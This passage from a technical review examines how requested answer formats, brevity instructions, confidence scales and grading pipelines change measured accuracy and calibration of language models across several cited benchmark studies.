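| ZebraLogic | 28 of 48 | −3.4 | −4.5 | −1.8 | −3.4 |
| GPQA | 7 of 48 | −3.2 | −4.7 | −6.9 | −7.3 |

Averaged across all formats, requesting a format lowered accuracy about half as much on GPQA as on MATH-500. For JSON alone, the losses on the two tests were nearly the same. Five of the six models lost between 4.7 and 14.1 points on GPQA when the prompt requested JSON. The exception, smollm3-3b, scored 22.9% in freeform, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had little accuracy to lose.

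MATH-500 and GPQA test more than recall. MATH-500's competition problems require calculation, and GPQA's multiple-choice questions require both specialist knowledge and reasoning. None of these studies compared JSON with freeform answers on SimpleQA or TriviaQA, which ask short factual questions without answer options. Kim and Kang used TriviaQA, but they kept each answer fixed while changing the scoring context, so their main experiment could not show whether the context affects accuracy.

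A format request would probably reduce accuracy less on a simple factual question. A model can often recall an answer such as "tungsten" without intermediate steps, so the format has little reasoning to disrupt. Lee and colleagues similarly expect that simpler extraction tasks may show smaller effects. But the GPQA results for JSON are a good reason not to assume that there is no effect.

The drop in accuracy might also vary among factual questions. Answering "Who was the British monarch when chemists first isolated tungsten?" requires finding the date and then matching it to a reign. A JSON object with only an answer field leaves no room to write out those steps. An average over a factual benchmark could therefore hide a loss on questions that combine several facts.

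### A study that found enforcement more costly

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reaches the opposite conclusion about the main source of the loss. Verma tested three open models on 200 GSM8K problems, with five random seeds and no reasoning mode.

| Accuracy, or change in points | Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeform | 83.9% | 73.8% | 90.9% |
| JSON requested | 80.5% | 79.5% | 95.1% |
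| Change from the request | −3.4 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| JSON enforced | 55.2% | 75.1% | 93.9% |
| Further change from enforcement | −25.3 | −4.4 | −1.2 |

Verma describes the enforced result for gpt-oss-20b as noisy. In an earlier run, Qwen3-8B's freeform accuracy was only 27.2% because its reasoning mode was on and many responses reached the token limit before giving an answer. Verma turned off reasoning mode for all three models and repeated the experiment.

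For two of Verma's three models, enforcing the format lowered accuracy by amounts fairly close to the 1.6-point average that Lee and colleagues found. The loss was much larger for the third, Llama-3.1-8B, which Lee and colleagues did not test. The two studies' results differ more clearly on the effect of requesting the format, which raised accuracy for two of Verma's models but lowered it in most of Lee and colleagues' comparisons.

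Both studies tested Qwen3-8B with JSON and without reasoning mode, so differences between models cannot explain their different results for it.

| Test | Change from requesting JSON | Further change from enforcing it |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (Verma) | +4.2 | −1.2 |
| MATH-500 (Lee and colleagues) | −9.1 | −6.5 |
| GPQA (Lee and colleagues) | −7.6 | −2.7 |
| ZebraLogic (Lee and colleagues) | −8.3 | −2.1 |

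One likely reason is that the task is easy for the model. Qwen3-8B can solve over 90% of the GSM8K problems, which usually take a few steps of arithmetic, so a somewhat shorter or differently organised solution may still reach the correct answer.

Grading might explain why requesting JSON appeared to help. Elsewhere in the book, Verma extracts answers from the same Qwen3-8B responses in three ways and gets scores from 54.6% to 90.4%. If the grader missed some correct freeform answers, putting the answer in a labelled field would raise the score without improving the arithmetic. Lee and colleagues used a language model to grade MATH-500 partly to avoid penalising one format more than another. The prompts and JSON fields may also have differed, and the published results are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

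The proof discussed earlier shows that, with the same prompt, masking can only preserve or raise the probability of a right answer that the mask permits. Apart from random variation or a software fault, Llama-3.1-8B's loss of 25.3 points therefore means that at least a quarter of its responses without the mask were right but had a form that the mask would have blocked. Perhaps Llama solved the problem in ordinary text before writing the JSON, and the mask prevented this by making it start with a brace. It could still have reasoned inside the JSON object if the schema's fields allowed it, but Verma's chapter does not list them.

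In Lee and colleagues' larger study, requesting a format reduced accuracy more on average than enforcing it, but enforcement can still reduce accuracy greatly for a particular model and format. The results therefore do not support a general rule about which causes most of the loss. Verma sensibly recommends comparing accuracy with and without the mask on the model that a developer plans to use. That comparison also needs a freeform condition, because otherwise it would miss any loss caused by the request.

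### Brief answers and false premises

Asking a model for a short answer can change its accuracy even when the answer needs no special syntax. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of model safety, tested such requests on 17 models. The questions came from satirical articles and misleading online posts in English, French and Spanish. One question was which country plans to send elite units to secure French institutions if a certain party wins an election. The plan comes from satire, so a model should not present it as real.

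One study compared four neutral prompts with four instructions to answer briefly. It tested most models on 446 items with a brevity instruction and 430 with a neutral prompt. The brevity instructions significantly affected 11 of the 17 models and lowered their resistance to misinformation by up to 20%. The affected models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant effect.

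Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that brevity keeps models from giving the nuance or justification needed to reject a false claim. Lack of space cannot be the whole explanation, since "No such plan exists" is only four words. An instruction to answer in a few words may also make a model more likely to give the kind of answer the question's wording suggests, such as the name of a country.

A model passes a question with a false premise if it rejects the premise or says it knows of no such event. When the question is reasonable but the source gives a joke answer, any reply passes, even a wrong one, unless it presents the joke as fact. The score therefore does not measure ordinary factual accuracy. *Phare* also contains 679 factual questions from news and Wikipedia, but its significance tests for brevity cover only the satirical material.

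Grader bias could have contributed to the result. Three language models graded each answer by majority vote, and all three were also among the models being tested. If they were biased towards detailed answers, they might have marked short ones down. Human reviewers checked 99 of the judgements on misinformation and agreed with 94 of them (94.9%).

This check makes a large bias unlikely, but the paper does not give separate agreement rates for brief and neutral prompts. If half of the reviewed answers were brief and all five errors were among them, the error rate for brief answers would be about 10%, too low to explain a 20% drop but high enough to matter for smaller effects. The study also excluded reasoning models, which can examine a premise before giving a brief answer.

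### Brief answers from large models

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, reports a large effect in the opposite direction. Hakim first gave 31 models 1,485 questions from five benchmarks and found 115 on which small models did better than large ones. Three small and four large models then answered those 115 questions under three kinds of prompt, including a brief prompt that allowed some explanation, such as one sentence or up to 50 words, and an answer-only prompt that allowed none.

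| Models | Standard prompt | Brief prompt | Answer-only prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 40.2% | 66.5% | 61.7% |
| Small | 84.4% | 81.3% | 69.5% |

The brief prompt raised the large models' accuracy by 26.3 points and lowered the small models' accuracy by 3.1. It also cut the large models' median response from 197 tokens to 78. Hakim concludes that large models often make errors because they elaborate too much. Both groups did worse with the answer-only prompt than with the brief one, so a little explanation seems to have helped.

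The selection of questions probably exaggerates the benefit of the brief prompt. Hakim chose questions on which large models had done badly with the standard prompt. Some of those failures would have depended on accidents of wording, so almost any new prompt could have corrected some of them. Similarly, small models would tend to do slightly worse with a new prompt, because Hakim chose questions on which they had done well. Testing the brief prompt on all 1,485 questions would show whether it helps in general. Hakim acknowledges a related problem with the choice of models, which had an unusually large gap on these questions.

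The prompts also differed in the answer format they requested, not just in length. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the standard prompt was the question followed by "Answer:" and did not ask for a letter. The brief prompt asked for a letter and one sentence of explanation. The grader looked for an option letter and marked a response wrong if it found no clear answer. The benefit of the brief prompt might therefore come partly from specifying the answer format.

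The results for each benchmark support this concern. The gap in the table is the small models' accuracy minus the large models', in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Selected questions | Answer format in the standard prompt | Gap with standard prompt | Gap with brief prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science) | 28 | Not specified | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 29 | Not specified | 56.0 | 21.6 |
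| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics) | 11 | Not specified | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 13 | Not specified | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | 34 | Only "Yes" or "No" | 23.5 | 24.3 |

The gap shrank most on the three multiple-choice benchmarks. It hardly changed on BoolQ, the only benchmark whose standard prompt already specified the answer format (one word). Hakim attributes the BoolQ result to the need to combine information from several sentences. But the "brief" prompt for BoolQ allowed up to ten words and asked for a reason, so comparing it with the standard prompt did not test the effect of shortening answers.

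Hakim checked 200 responses by hand and found that the program had extracted 98.5% of the answers correctly. At that rate, there would be about 690 errors among the 46,035 original responses. The check is more reassuring about the full set of responses than about the selected questions. Those questions were selected because large models had low scores on them, so any errors that lowered large models' scores would be more common there.

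The GSM8K result is harder to attribute to a missing request for a letter, because the answer is a number and both prompts ask for a solution. It is therefore better evidence that long responses can cause large models to answer incorrectly, but it covers only 13 selected questions, and the reversal on MMLU-STEM covers only 11.

### Whether the two findings conflict

The effects point in opposite directions, but the same model could show both, because the studies measured different outcomes on different kinds of question. In *Phare*, a good response often has to challenge the question, and an instruction to be brief seems to make that less likely. In Hakim's experiment, the question has an answer that the model must reach and state clearly, and an instruction to be brief might keep the model from digressing or make its answer easier to grade.

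Neither study measures the effect of brevity on a representative set of plain factual questions. A one-word limit removes little that a model needs to answer "Which metal has the chemical symbol W?" If the question asks about the symbol J instead, the correct response is that no metal has it, and the limit could encourage the model to name one anyway. A test that included only questions with true premises would miss this risk.

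Models follow requests about length only loosely. When Verma asked Qwen3-8B to use 256 tokens for its reasoning on GSM8K, it used an average of 433, and when asked for 1,024, it used 735. Accuracy stayed between 89% and 92%. A comparison of "short" and "long" prompts therefore needs to report how long the responses actually were.

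## Stated confidence, hedging and agreement among repeated answers

A model can give the same answer under two formats and report very different confidence in it. *Stated confidence* is part of the model's output, so it depends on how the prompt requests it. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) includes two prompts that ask for the capital of Australia, with four lettered options. One requests confidence as a percentage, and the other a "hedge phrase" such as "possibly". A tester can compare a percentage directly with accuracy, but someone has to decide what number "possibly" stands for. The prompts also differ in that only the percentage version forbids explanations.

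### Numbers, labels and decisions

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested whether different requests for confidence lead to the same ranking of answers. They gave 3,000 questions to each of five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Half of the questions were factual, from PopQA and SimpleQA, and half were mathematical. The models expressed confidence in three ways:

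- a whole number from 0 to 100
- one of five labels, from "CERTAIN" to "NO_IDEA"
- a decision to answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing

Before the experiment, Ghosh and colleagues decided that a stable measure should have a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between every pair of formats. A rank correlation of 1 means that the measure ranks the answers in the same order in both formats, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

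| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | +0.126 |
| Number and decision | −0.069 |
| Label and decision | +0.247 |

The correlations were low partly because the numbers hardly varied. Of 15,000 numerical reports, 13,121 were 90 or higher. With so many values this close together, small differences such as 90 versus 95 determine most of the ranking.

A decision to pass is also a questionable measure of confidence. If *p* is the probability of being right, answering earns an average of *p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2 points, so it is better than passing whenever *p* exceeds two thirds. A perfectly consistent model would answer at both 70% and 99% confidence, so its decisions would not distinguish the two. But it would not pass at 90% or above, where answering earns at least 0.7 points on average. The Qwen models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they reported confidence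 that high, so this ceiling alone cannot explain the disagreement between their decisions and their reported confidence.

Models may not use expected points to decide whether to answer. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA under different stated scoring rules, each of which gave some points for declining to answer.

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Declining | Confidence needed to justify answering | Share of given answers that were wrong |
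|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 41.8% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 42.5% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never justified | 28.5% |

The model's error rate barely changed when the penalty for a wrong answer was multiplied by 100, although the increase should have made it far more selective. A larger reward for declining reduced errors, but the model still answered some questions even when declining always earned more. One therefore cannot infer a model's probability of being right from the announced points and its choice to answer or decline.

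The correlation of 0.126 between numbers and labels avoids this problem, because both are meant to describe how likely the answer is to be right. It is the study's best evidence that the format changes stated confidence. However, having only five labels creates many ties, and one model, a base model, used essentially two labels. Larger models may be more consistent than these small ones.

Asking for confidence can change whether a model answers. With Zong and colleagues' full prompt, which combined a confidence request, announced points and principles such as honesty, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the PopQA questions. Without the confidence request, it answered only 25%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 36% to 26%, but it became worse at choosing which questions to decline. A tester who adds a confidence field to such a prompt may therefore also change which questions the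 model answers.

### The range of the confidence scale

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested how the range of a numerical scale affects larger models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU and TruthfulQA and arithmetic problems from GSM8K.

On the usual confidence scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 for 68.4% of questions but was right on only 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often reported 95, and was right 85% of the time when it did. Round numbers remained common on unusual scales. GPT-5.2 reported multiples of five 76.8% of the time when the range was 0 to 73. When the range was 3 to 38, as many as 21.2% of a model's reports fell clearly outside it.

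Dai and Wang compare the scales using *meta-d'*, a measure from psychology of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They rescale every report to between 0 and 1, choose a threshold such as 0.9, and find the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers above it. The measure is the difference between the two shares after converting each to a z-score, its position on a normal distribution in standard deviations:

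$$\text{meta-}d' = z(\text{share of right answers above the threshold}) - z(\text{share of wrong answers above the threshold})$$

If 84% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones have confidence above the threshold, meta-d' is about 2. If the two shares are equal, meta-d' is 0. The table shows the results for four of the models.

| Model | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 20 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
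| GPT-5.2 | 1.68 | 1.75 | 1.92 | 1.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.30 | 1.40 | 1.52 | 1.42 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 1.28 | 1.40 | 1.55 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.34 | 1.22 |

The 0 to 20 scale gave the highest meta-d' for all seven models in this comparison, but the values exceeded those from the 0 to 100 scale by only 0.03 to 0.12.

The 0 to 20 scale may have this advantage because it weakens models' tendency to write round numbers. In two open models, multiples of five received 92% to 94% of the probability among the leading tokens on the 0 to 100 scale and 67% to 70% on the 0 to 20 scale, although they make up between a fifth and a quarter of the points on both. The advantage does not come from finer distinctions, since the 0 to 20 scale has 21 points, as many as there are multiples of five from 0 to 100.

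The choice of threshold could also affect the comparison. A report of 95 rescales to 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 100 but to 0.875 on a scale from 60 to 100, so it is above a threshold of 0.9 on the first scale and below it on the second. GPT-5.2's meta-d' fell from 1.84 to 1.38 on the 60 to 100 scale, and some of that decrease may reflect where the numbers it reported most often were relative to the threshold. Comparing AUROC across the scales would avoid this problem because AUROC does not depend on a single threshold.

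The improvement in calibration depends heavily on the binning used to calculate ECE. With ten bins of equal width, GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU was 0.082 on the 0 to 100 scale and 0.054 on the 0 to 20 scale. When each bin held the same number of answers, it was 0.051 and 0.048, so nearly all of the improvement disappeared.

Zong and colleagues tested four versions of the confidence request with GPT-4o mini on PopQA and found no clear advantage for the shorter scale.

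| Scale | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| 0 to 20 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 0% to 100% | 0.36 | 0.41 |

This does not directly contradict Dai and Wang, because the studies used different models and measures. GPT-4o mini was wrong on about 62% of the questions, so its general overconfidence could dominate both scores and hide a small improvement in how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A 0 to 20 scale is a reasonable choice, but it probably won't correct overconfidence.

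### Stable averages and unstable confidence

Zong and colleagues conclude from such results that stated confidence is robust to changes of scale. They also reworded their prompt in four ways, and the Brier score stayed between about 0.33 and 0.35. Average scores can stay the same while the confidence in every answer changes, so these findings do not necessarily contradict the correlations that Ghosh and colleagues report.

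| Answer | Confidence under format 1 | Confidence under format 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Right | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Under both formats, mean confidence is 0.8, ECE is 0.3, the Brier score is 0.35 and AUROC is 0.5, yet the correlation between the two columns is −1. A developer who withheld answers with confidence below 0.8 would withhold a completely different pair under each format. If confidence separated right from wrong answers well, the ranking could not change this freely without affecting AUROC, but the order among the right answers or among the wrong ones could still change.

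Xia and colleagues do compare confidence question by question, and their robustness scores for stated confidence were 0.99 on SciQ and 0.98 on PopQA. High scores are easy to get when confidence hardly varies. If a model gives every answer a confidence between 0.9 and 1, the standard deviation across prompts cannot exceed 0.05, even if each prompt ranks the answers differently. A model that always reported 0.95 would get a perfect score. In the same tests, stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.64 on SciQ and 0.66 on PopQA, and changed little when the answer's meaning changed.

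It also matters which part of the prompt changes. Xia and colleagues reworded the instruction that tells the model to answer the question. Ghosh and colleagues made a much larger change by asking for confidence as labels or a decision instead of a number.

Combining easy and hard sets of questions can also make two measures seem to agree. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with the output of a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Across all questions, the correlation between the two measures was 0.086. It rose to 0.83 after the researchers recalibrated both measures separately for each model and set of questions. Most of this increase came from differences in difficulty between the sets, so it is not good evidence that the measures agree about individual questions.

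The two kinds of evidence are therefore compatible. A new scale or wording may barely change average calibration on a benchmark, but this does not justify treating the confidence scores as interchangeable when deciding which answers to trust.

### High confidence without visible reasoning

A format can also lower accuracy without lowering stated confidence as much. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 540 synthetic cases, mostly about things like dice, coins and timers, and found a large mismatch of this kind. The training taught the model to answer questions that the supplied data could settle and to decline questions about unpredictable events.

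The test questions came with a panel of data about cryptocurrency, sports or weather. One answerable question was whether a listed market indicator was above 42.6. The model had to read the panel rather than recall a fact. Half of the correct answers were yes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| | Natural prompt | Rigid prompt |
|---|---|---|
| What the prompt requests | Reasoning, then a decision and a probability | A decision and a probability inside answer tags |
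| Responses with visible reasoning, main training run | 288 of 288 | 0 of 288 |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 95.8% | 57.2% |
| Mean stated confidence | About 90% | 84.0% |

Accuracy was 39 percentage points lower with the rigid prompt than with the natural prompt, which left it only slightly better than guessing. Stated confidence was only about 6 points lower, so it would have given a user little warning of the drop. The rigid prompt's figures cover 409 answers from seven trained versions of the model.

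The training may have caused much of this overconfidence. Its example answers gave only two probabilities of "yes": 90% when the correct answer was yes and 10% when it was no. The model therefore learned to express about 90% confidence in whichever answer it chose. It sometimes produced other values, but Aggarwal acknowledges that the training damaged its ability to express degrees of uncertainty. Models without this training might lower their confidence more when they cannot reason.

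The cause of the lower accuracy is also uncertain. The rigid prompt offered a web search as a third option, so it differed from the natural prompt in more than the tags and the space for reasoning. The tags alone do not prevent reasoning. Another prompt with the same tags asked for one sentence of reasoning, and the model wrote one in all 240 responses. With that prompt, the model never chose the wrong side on answerable questions, although it sometimes gave a probability of exactly 50.

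Aggarwal concludes that the model performs well when the format leaves room to reason. But the prompt that asked for one sentence of reasoning put it after the decision and the probability, so it could not have influenced either. In one response, the model gave a probability of 50 and then correctly explained why the answer was yes. That test also used different questions. Losing the chance to reason is still a plausible explanation for the 57.2% accuracy, especially given the effects of reasoning discussed earlier, but this experiment does not isolate its effect.

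Twelve frontier models, by contrast, made one error in 859 answers to the same answerable questions with the three-option prompt. The experiment is therefore a reason for caution about small fine-tuned models, but it does not establish that answer tags make models in general overconfident about facts.

### Demands for a straight answer

Models' answers also include hedges such as "probably" and "it depends", even when nobody asks for a confidence score. Demanding a direct answer may remove these hedges. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), an experiment published on the forum LessWrong, tested this with GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

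The experiment used 50 factual questions, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, and 50 opinion questions, such as whether remote work is better than office work. Each model received every question in three versions, for a total of 900 responses. One version invited caveats, one contained only the question, and one ended with "I need a straight answer. No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me." GPT-4o-mini scored the hedging in each response from 0 (none) to 4 (excessive).

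| Type of question | Caveats invited | Question alone | Straight answer demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Opinion | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |

Demanding a straight answer greatly reduced hedging on questions of opinion. It could hardly reduce hedging on factual questions, because the models rarely hedged when they received the question alone. Inviting caveats had a larger effect on factual questions. For example, it led all three models to hedge heavily about the number of continents, which depends on the convention.

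The factual questions were probably too easy to show whether such a demand hides useful uncertainty. A model has no reason to hedge about who wrote *Hamlet*. On difficult questions, removing the hedges would remove a useful warning if the model hedged mainly when it was wrong, but little would be lost if it hedged equally often on right and wrong answers. The experiment did not score correctness, so it cannot distinguish these possibilities.

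The scores are also approximate. A human reviewer gave the same score as GPT-4o-mini to 67 of 100 sampled responses and came within one point on 92. Each model answered each version of a question only once. The prompts also differed in content as well as tone, since one explicitly invited caveats and another forbade them.

When asked to be direct, a model may also hedge after its answer instead of leaving the hedge out. Asked whether eating meat is ethical, Claude Haiku 4.5 said that it was not, then explained that such a direct answer was misleading. A one-word limit would have left only the answer, without the correction. The same could happen with a factual question whose answer depends on a definition or a date.

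### Agreement among repeated answers

Repeated sampling doesn't require a model to describe its own confidence, and it may separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. Ghosh and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and compared the agreement among those answers to the models' stated confidence, expressed with the five labels. The table covers 842 questions for which they had both measures, and the models answered about 28% of these correctly.

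| Measure | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

*Resolution* is higher when accuracy differs more between levels of confidence. Sampling agreement had twice the resolution of stated confidence and a better Brier score, but a worse ECE. After recalibration, stated confidence had a low ECE largely because it stayed close to the models' overall accuracy. However, sampling takes about ten times as much computation because the model answers each question ten times.

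Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) also found in *When Models Hesitate* that answers are more likely to be wrong when they vary between repetitions. They tested reasoning, multiple-choice questions and tasks with constraints on the output. This suggests that agreement among repeated answers is useful for spotting errors in several settings, but comparing different tasks does not show how format affects agreement on the same question.

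A format could change measured agreement by making answers easier or harder to match. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a model could correctly answer "Charles Darwin" or give a sentence that names Darwin as the author and adds the book's date. A program that checks whether each answer implies the other may not match the two, because the sentence contains an extra fact. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) tested 1,000 such pairs, each with the shortest and longest correct answers from 20 samples. A standard program of this kind gave them an average score of 0.291 out of 1. Asking for one word would remove this source of apparent disagreement without making the model more consistent about the fact.

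*Semantic entropy*, a measure related to agreement, groups answers by meaning and calculates how evenly the probability is spread across the groups. *FESTA* (2025) shows that with a fixed list of distinct options, this becomes ordinary entropy over the options, because each option is its own group. A fixed list also raises the lowest possible agreement. Ten freeform answers can all differ, so the most common answer's share can be as low as 10%. With four options, at least three of ten readable answers must match, so the share is at least 30%.

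Format enforcement can change the answers themselves. In the Nicaragua example, the wrong answer, "San Juan", would make up 62.5% of repeated samples with the mask and 5% without it.

Even without a mask, a format request might also make answers less varied. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) compared one-word answers in ordinary text with answers in several data formats. Requests for JSON or XML made the models' answers more alike, requests for YAML or CSV did not, and an arbitrary wrapper made them less alike. The paper suggests that training models to use software tools, which often exchange data in JSON, is part of the reason.

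That experiment measured how unusual each model's answers were compared with the other models' answers, not how often one model repeated itself. A model that gave the same unusual word every time would have perfect sampling agreement but still differ from the others. The role markers in chat prompts can also make a model's stories more alike, even at a high temperature, but a story has no single correct answer for the samples to converge on.

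No published experiment seems to directly test whether answer format changes agreement among repeated answers to factual questions. Such an experiment would sample repeated answers to the same questions in each format, at the same temperature, and match them by a rule that ignores length. It would also need to compare how well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones (AUROC), because a format could raise agreement by making the model repeat wrong answers as consistently as right ones, which would make agreement less useful as a measure of confidence.

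## Answer extraction and grading as a source of apparent format effects

An answer format can appear to lower accuracy because of how a benchmark scores the responses. Scoring takes five steps, and an error in any of them can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

| Step | What happens | How a right answer about tungsten can count as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | The model writes until it finishes or reaches a token limit | The limit stops the model after "The symbol W comes from wolfram, an old name for" |
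| Parse | A program looks for the answer in the response | The program expects bare JSON, but the model puts its JSON in a code fence |
| Normalise | The program removes differences that should not matter, such as capitals and spaces | It leaves the full stop in "Tungsten." |
| Match | The program compares the result with the reference answer | The reference is "tungsten", but the model wrote "wolfram" |
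| Grade | A rule or a judge model decides whether the answer counts | The judge rejects "tungsten, first isolated in 1783" because the reference has no date |

The *parse rate* is the share of responses from which the program can extract an answer. Benchmarks usually count the rest as wrong, so a format that lowers the parse rate can lower the score even if the answers are just as good.

In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), token limits cut off 65% of responses on MMLU and 57% on MedQA, a medical exam. The parser failed on only 5% to 12% of the MMLU responses, so it must have extracted answers from most of the unfinished ones, whether or not those were the model's final answers. *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026) traced a 76-point accuracy gap in labelling security logs to a field-name mismatch at the parsing step. *xFinder* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that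 Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 80.3%, 77.0% and 2.2% on GSM8K in three evaluation frameworks, all of which extracted answers with fixed text patterns.

Some errors raise scores. If the right answer is 2, a parser might take the 2 from "On day 2, Sally bought 9 dolls", an example from *From Next-Token to Mathematics* (2024), and mark the response correct. But most errors lower scores. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on answer checkers, when rule-based checkers accept a mathematics answer, it is right at least 99% of the time, but they also reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. A format that makes correct answers look unusual will therefore tend to lower the score.

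Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured the losses from parsing and matching separately. They asked 36 models to end each response with "Final answer:" followed by the answer, then graded the responses with fixed rules. They compared the results with the verdicts of a judge model, which agreed with human reviewers 97.5% of the time. The table shows how much the rules changed measured accuracy, in percentage points.

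| Model | Type of question | Parsing failures | Matching errors | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | Mathematics | −29.0 | −1.4 | −30.4 |
| Llama-3 70B | Questions about a passage | −0.1 | −18.3 | −18.4 |
| Gemma-3 27B | Questions about a passage | 0.0 | −28.7 | −28.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | Multiple choice | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Qwen-3 32B | Multiple choice | −0.5 | −23.3 | −23.8 |

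Gemma-3 27B followed the format almost perfectly on questions about a passage but still lost 28.7 points. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues attribute many such losses to wordy answers that fail to match a short reference answer. A high parse rate therefore doesn't guarantee fair grading. The rules also moved Qwen-3 32B down about 18 places in the ranking on multiple-choice questions.

### How wrappers change the parse rate

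*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) measured how much accuracy depends on the wrapper around the answer. Four models answered 200 questions from each of seven benchmarks, five times with each of five wrappers, for 140,000 responses in total. The models were asked for the answer alone, a JSON object, labelled lines, labelled lines between markers, or reasoning followed by an answer line, but nothing enforced these formats.

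The Format Sensitivity Index (FSI) is a model's accuracy on a benchmark with the best wrapper minus its accuracy with the worst. Mehta defines the Parseability Sensitivity Index (PSI) the same way for the parse rate. The table gives each model's average over the seven benchmarks.

| Model | FSI | PSI |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.763 | 0.969 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.221 | 0.284 |
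| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.024 | 0.003 |

Phi-4's accuracy with JSON was only 0.7%. The prompt asked for a single JSON object without Markdown, but 85.3% of Phi-4's responses began with a code fence, and the program could read only 2.8% of all responses. An FSI of 0.763 means that Phi-4's accuracy with the best wrapper for each benchmark averaged at least 76%, so it could answer many of the questions. Removing the fences before parsing would probably have recovered much of the loss. The published extraction rules, such as taking the first letter from A to E, seem to work on an answer inside a fence, so the program may have tried to parse the JSON before applying them.

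Across the 140 combinations of model, benchmark and wrapper, accuracy and parse rate had a correlation of 0.825. In a regression that allowed for differences between models, benchmarks and wrappers, a parse rate 10 points higher went with accuracy about 8 points higher. Mehta concludes that many of the changes in score depend on whether a program can read the output. Part of this relationship is simple arithmetic, because unreadable answers count as wrong:

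$$\text{accuracy} = \text{parse rate} \times \text{accuracy among readable answers}$$

When the parse rate is near zero, measured accuracy must also be near zero, even if the model's answers are correct. The regression is good evidence that wrappers affected the score by changing whether answers could be parsed, but it does not show that the unparsed answers were correct.

The study also disadvantaged the wrapper that asked for reasoning, because Mehta limited every response to 24 tokens, or roughly 18 English words. The reasoning and the answer both had to fit within that limit, so a model that reasoned for two sentences might never reach the answer line. On numerical questions, the program took the last number in the response, so it could mistake a number from unfinished reasoning for the answer. The response would then count as readable but wrong, so the error would not lower the parse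 rate. The reasoning wrapper still gave the best accuracy for some combinations of model and benchmark, perhaps because some models kept their reasoning very short.

Qwen-2.5-72B's range of 2.4 points could be mostly noise, since the best of five scores is nearly always a little higher than the worst.

Differences in parse rate can also make short answers look better than they are. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of compressed prompts and answers, found that Gemma-4-E4B's parse rate on MMLU-STEM was 49% without compression and 39 points higher with it. The study therefore does not report accuracy gains where the parse rate without compression was below 95%. The same problem may have affected Hakim's results for brief prompts.

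### Fragile models or rigid grading

A longer-running dispute concerns small changes to prompt layout. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed details such as colons, spaces, capitals and option numbering without changing the wording of the task. They tested models such as LLaMA-2 with ten random layouts on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with solved examples in the prompt. The median gap between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 percentage points, and the gap reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. On one task, replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

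These results did not depend on a parser, because Sclar and colleagues took the valid option with the highest probability as the model's answer. They also tried a stricter method, which checked whether the written output began with the right answer. Under this method, a single small change in layout moved accuracy by at least five points 24% of the time, compared with 11% when they used the probabilities.

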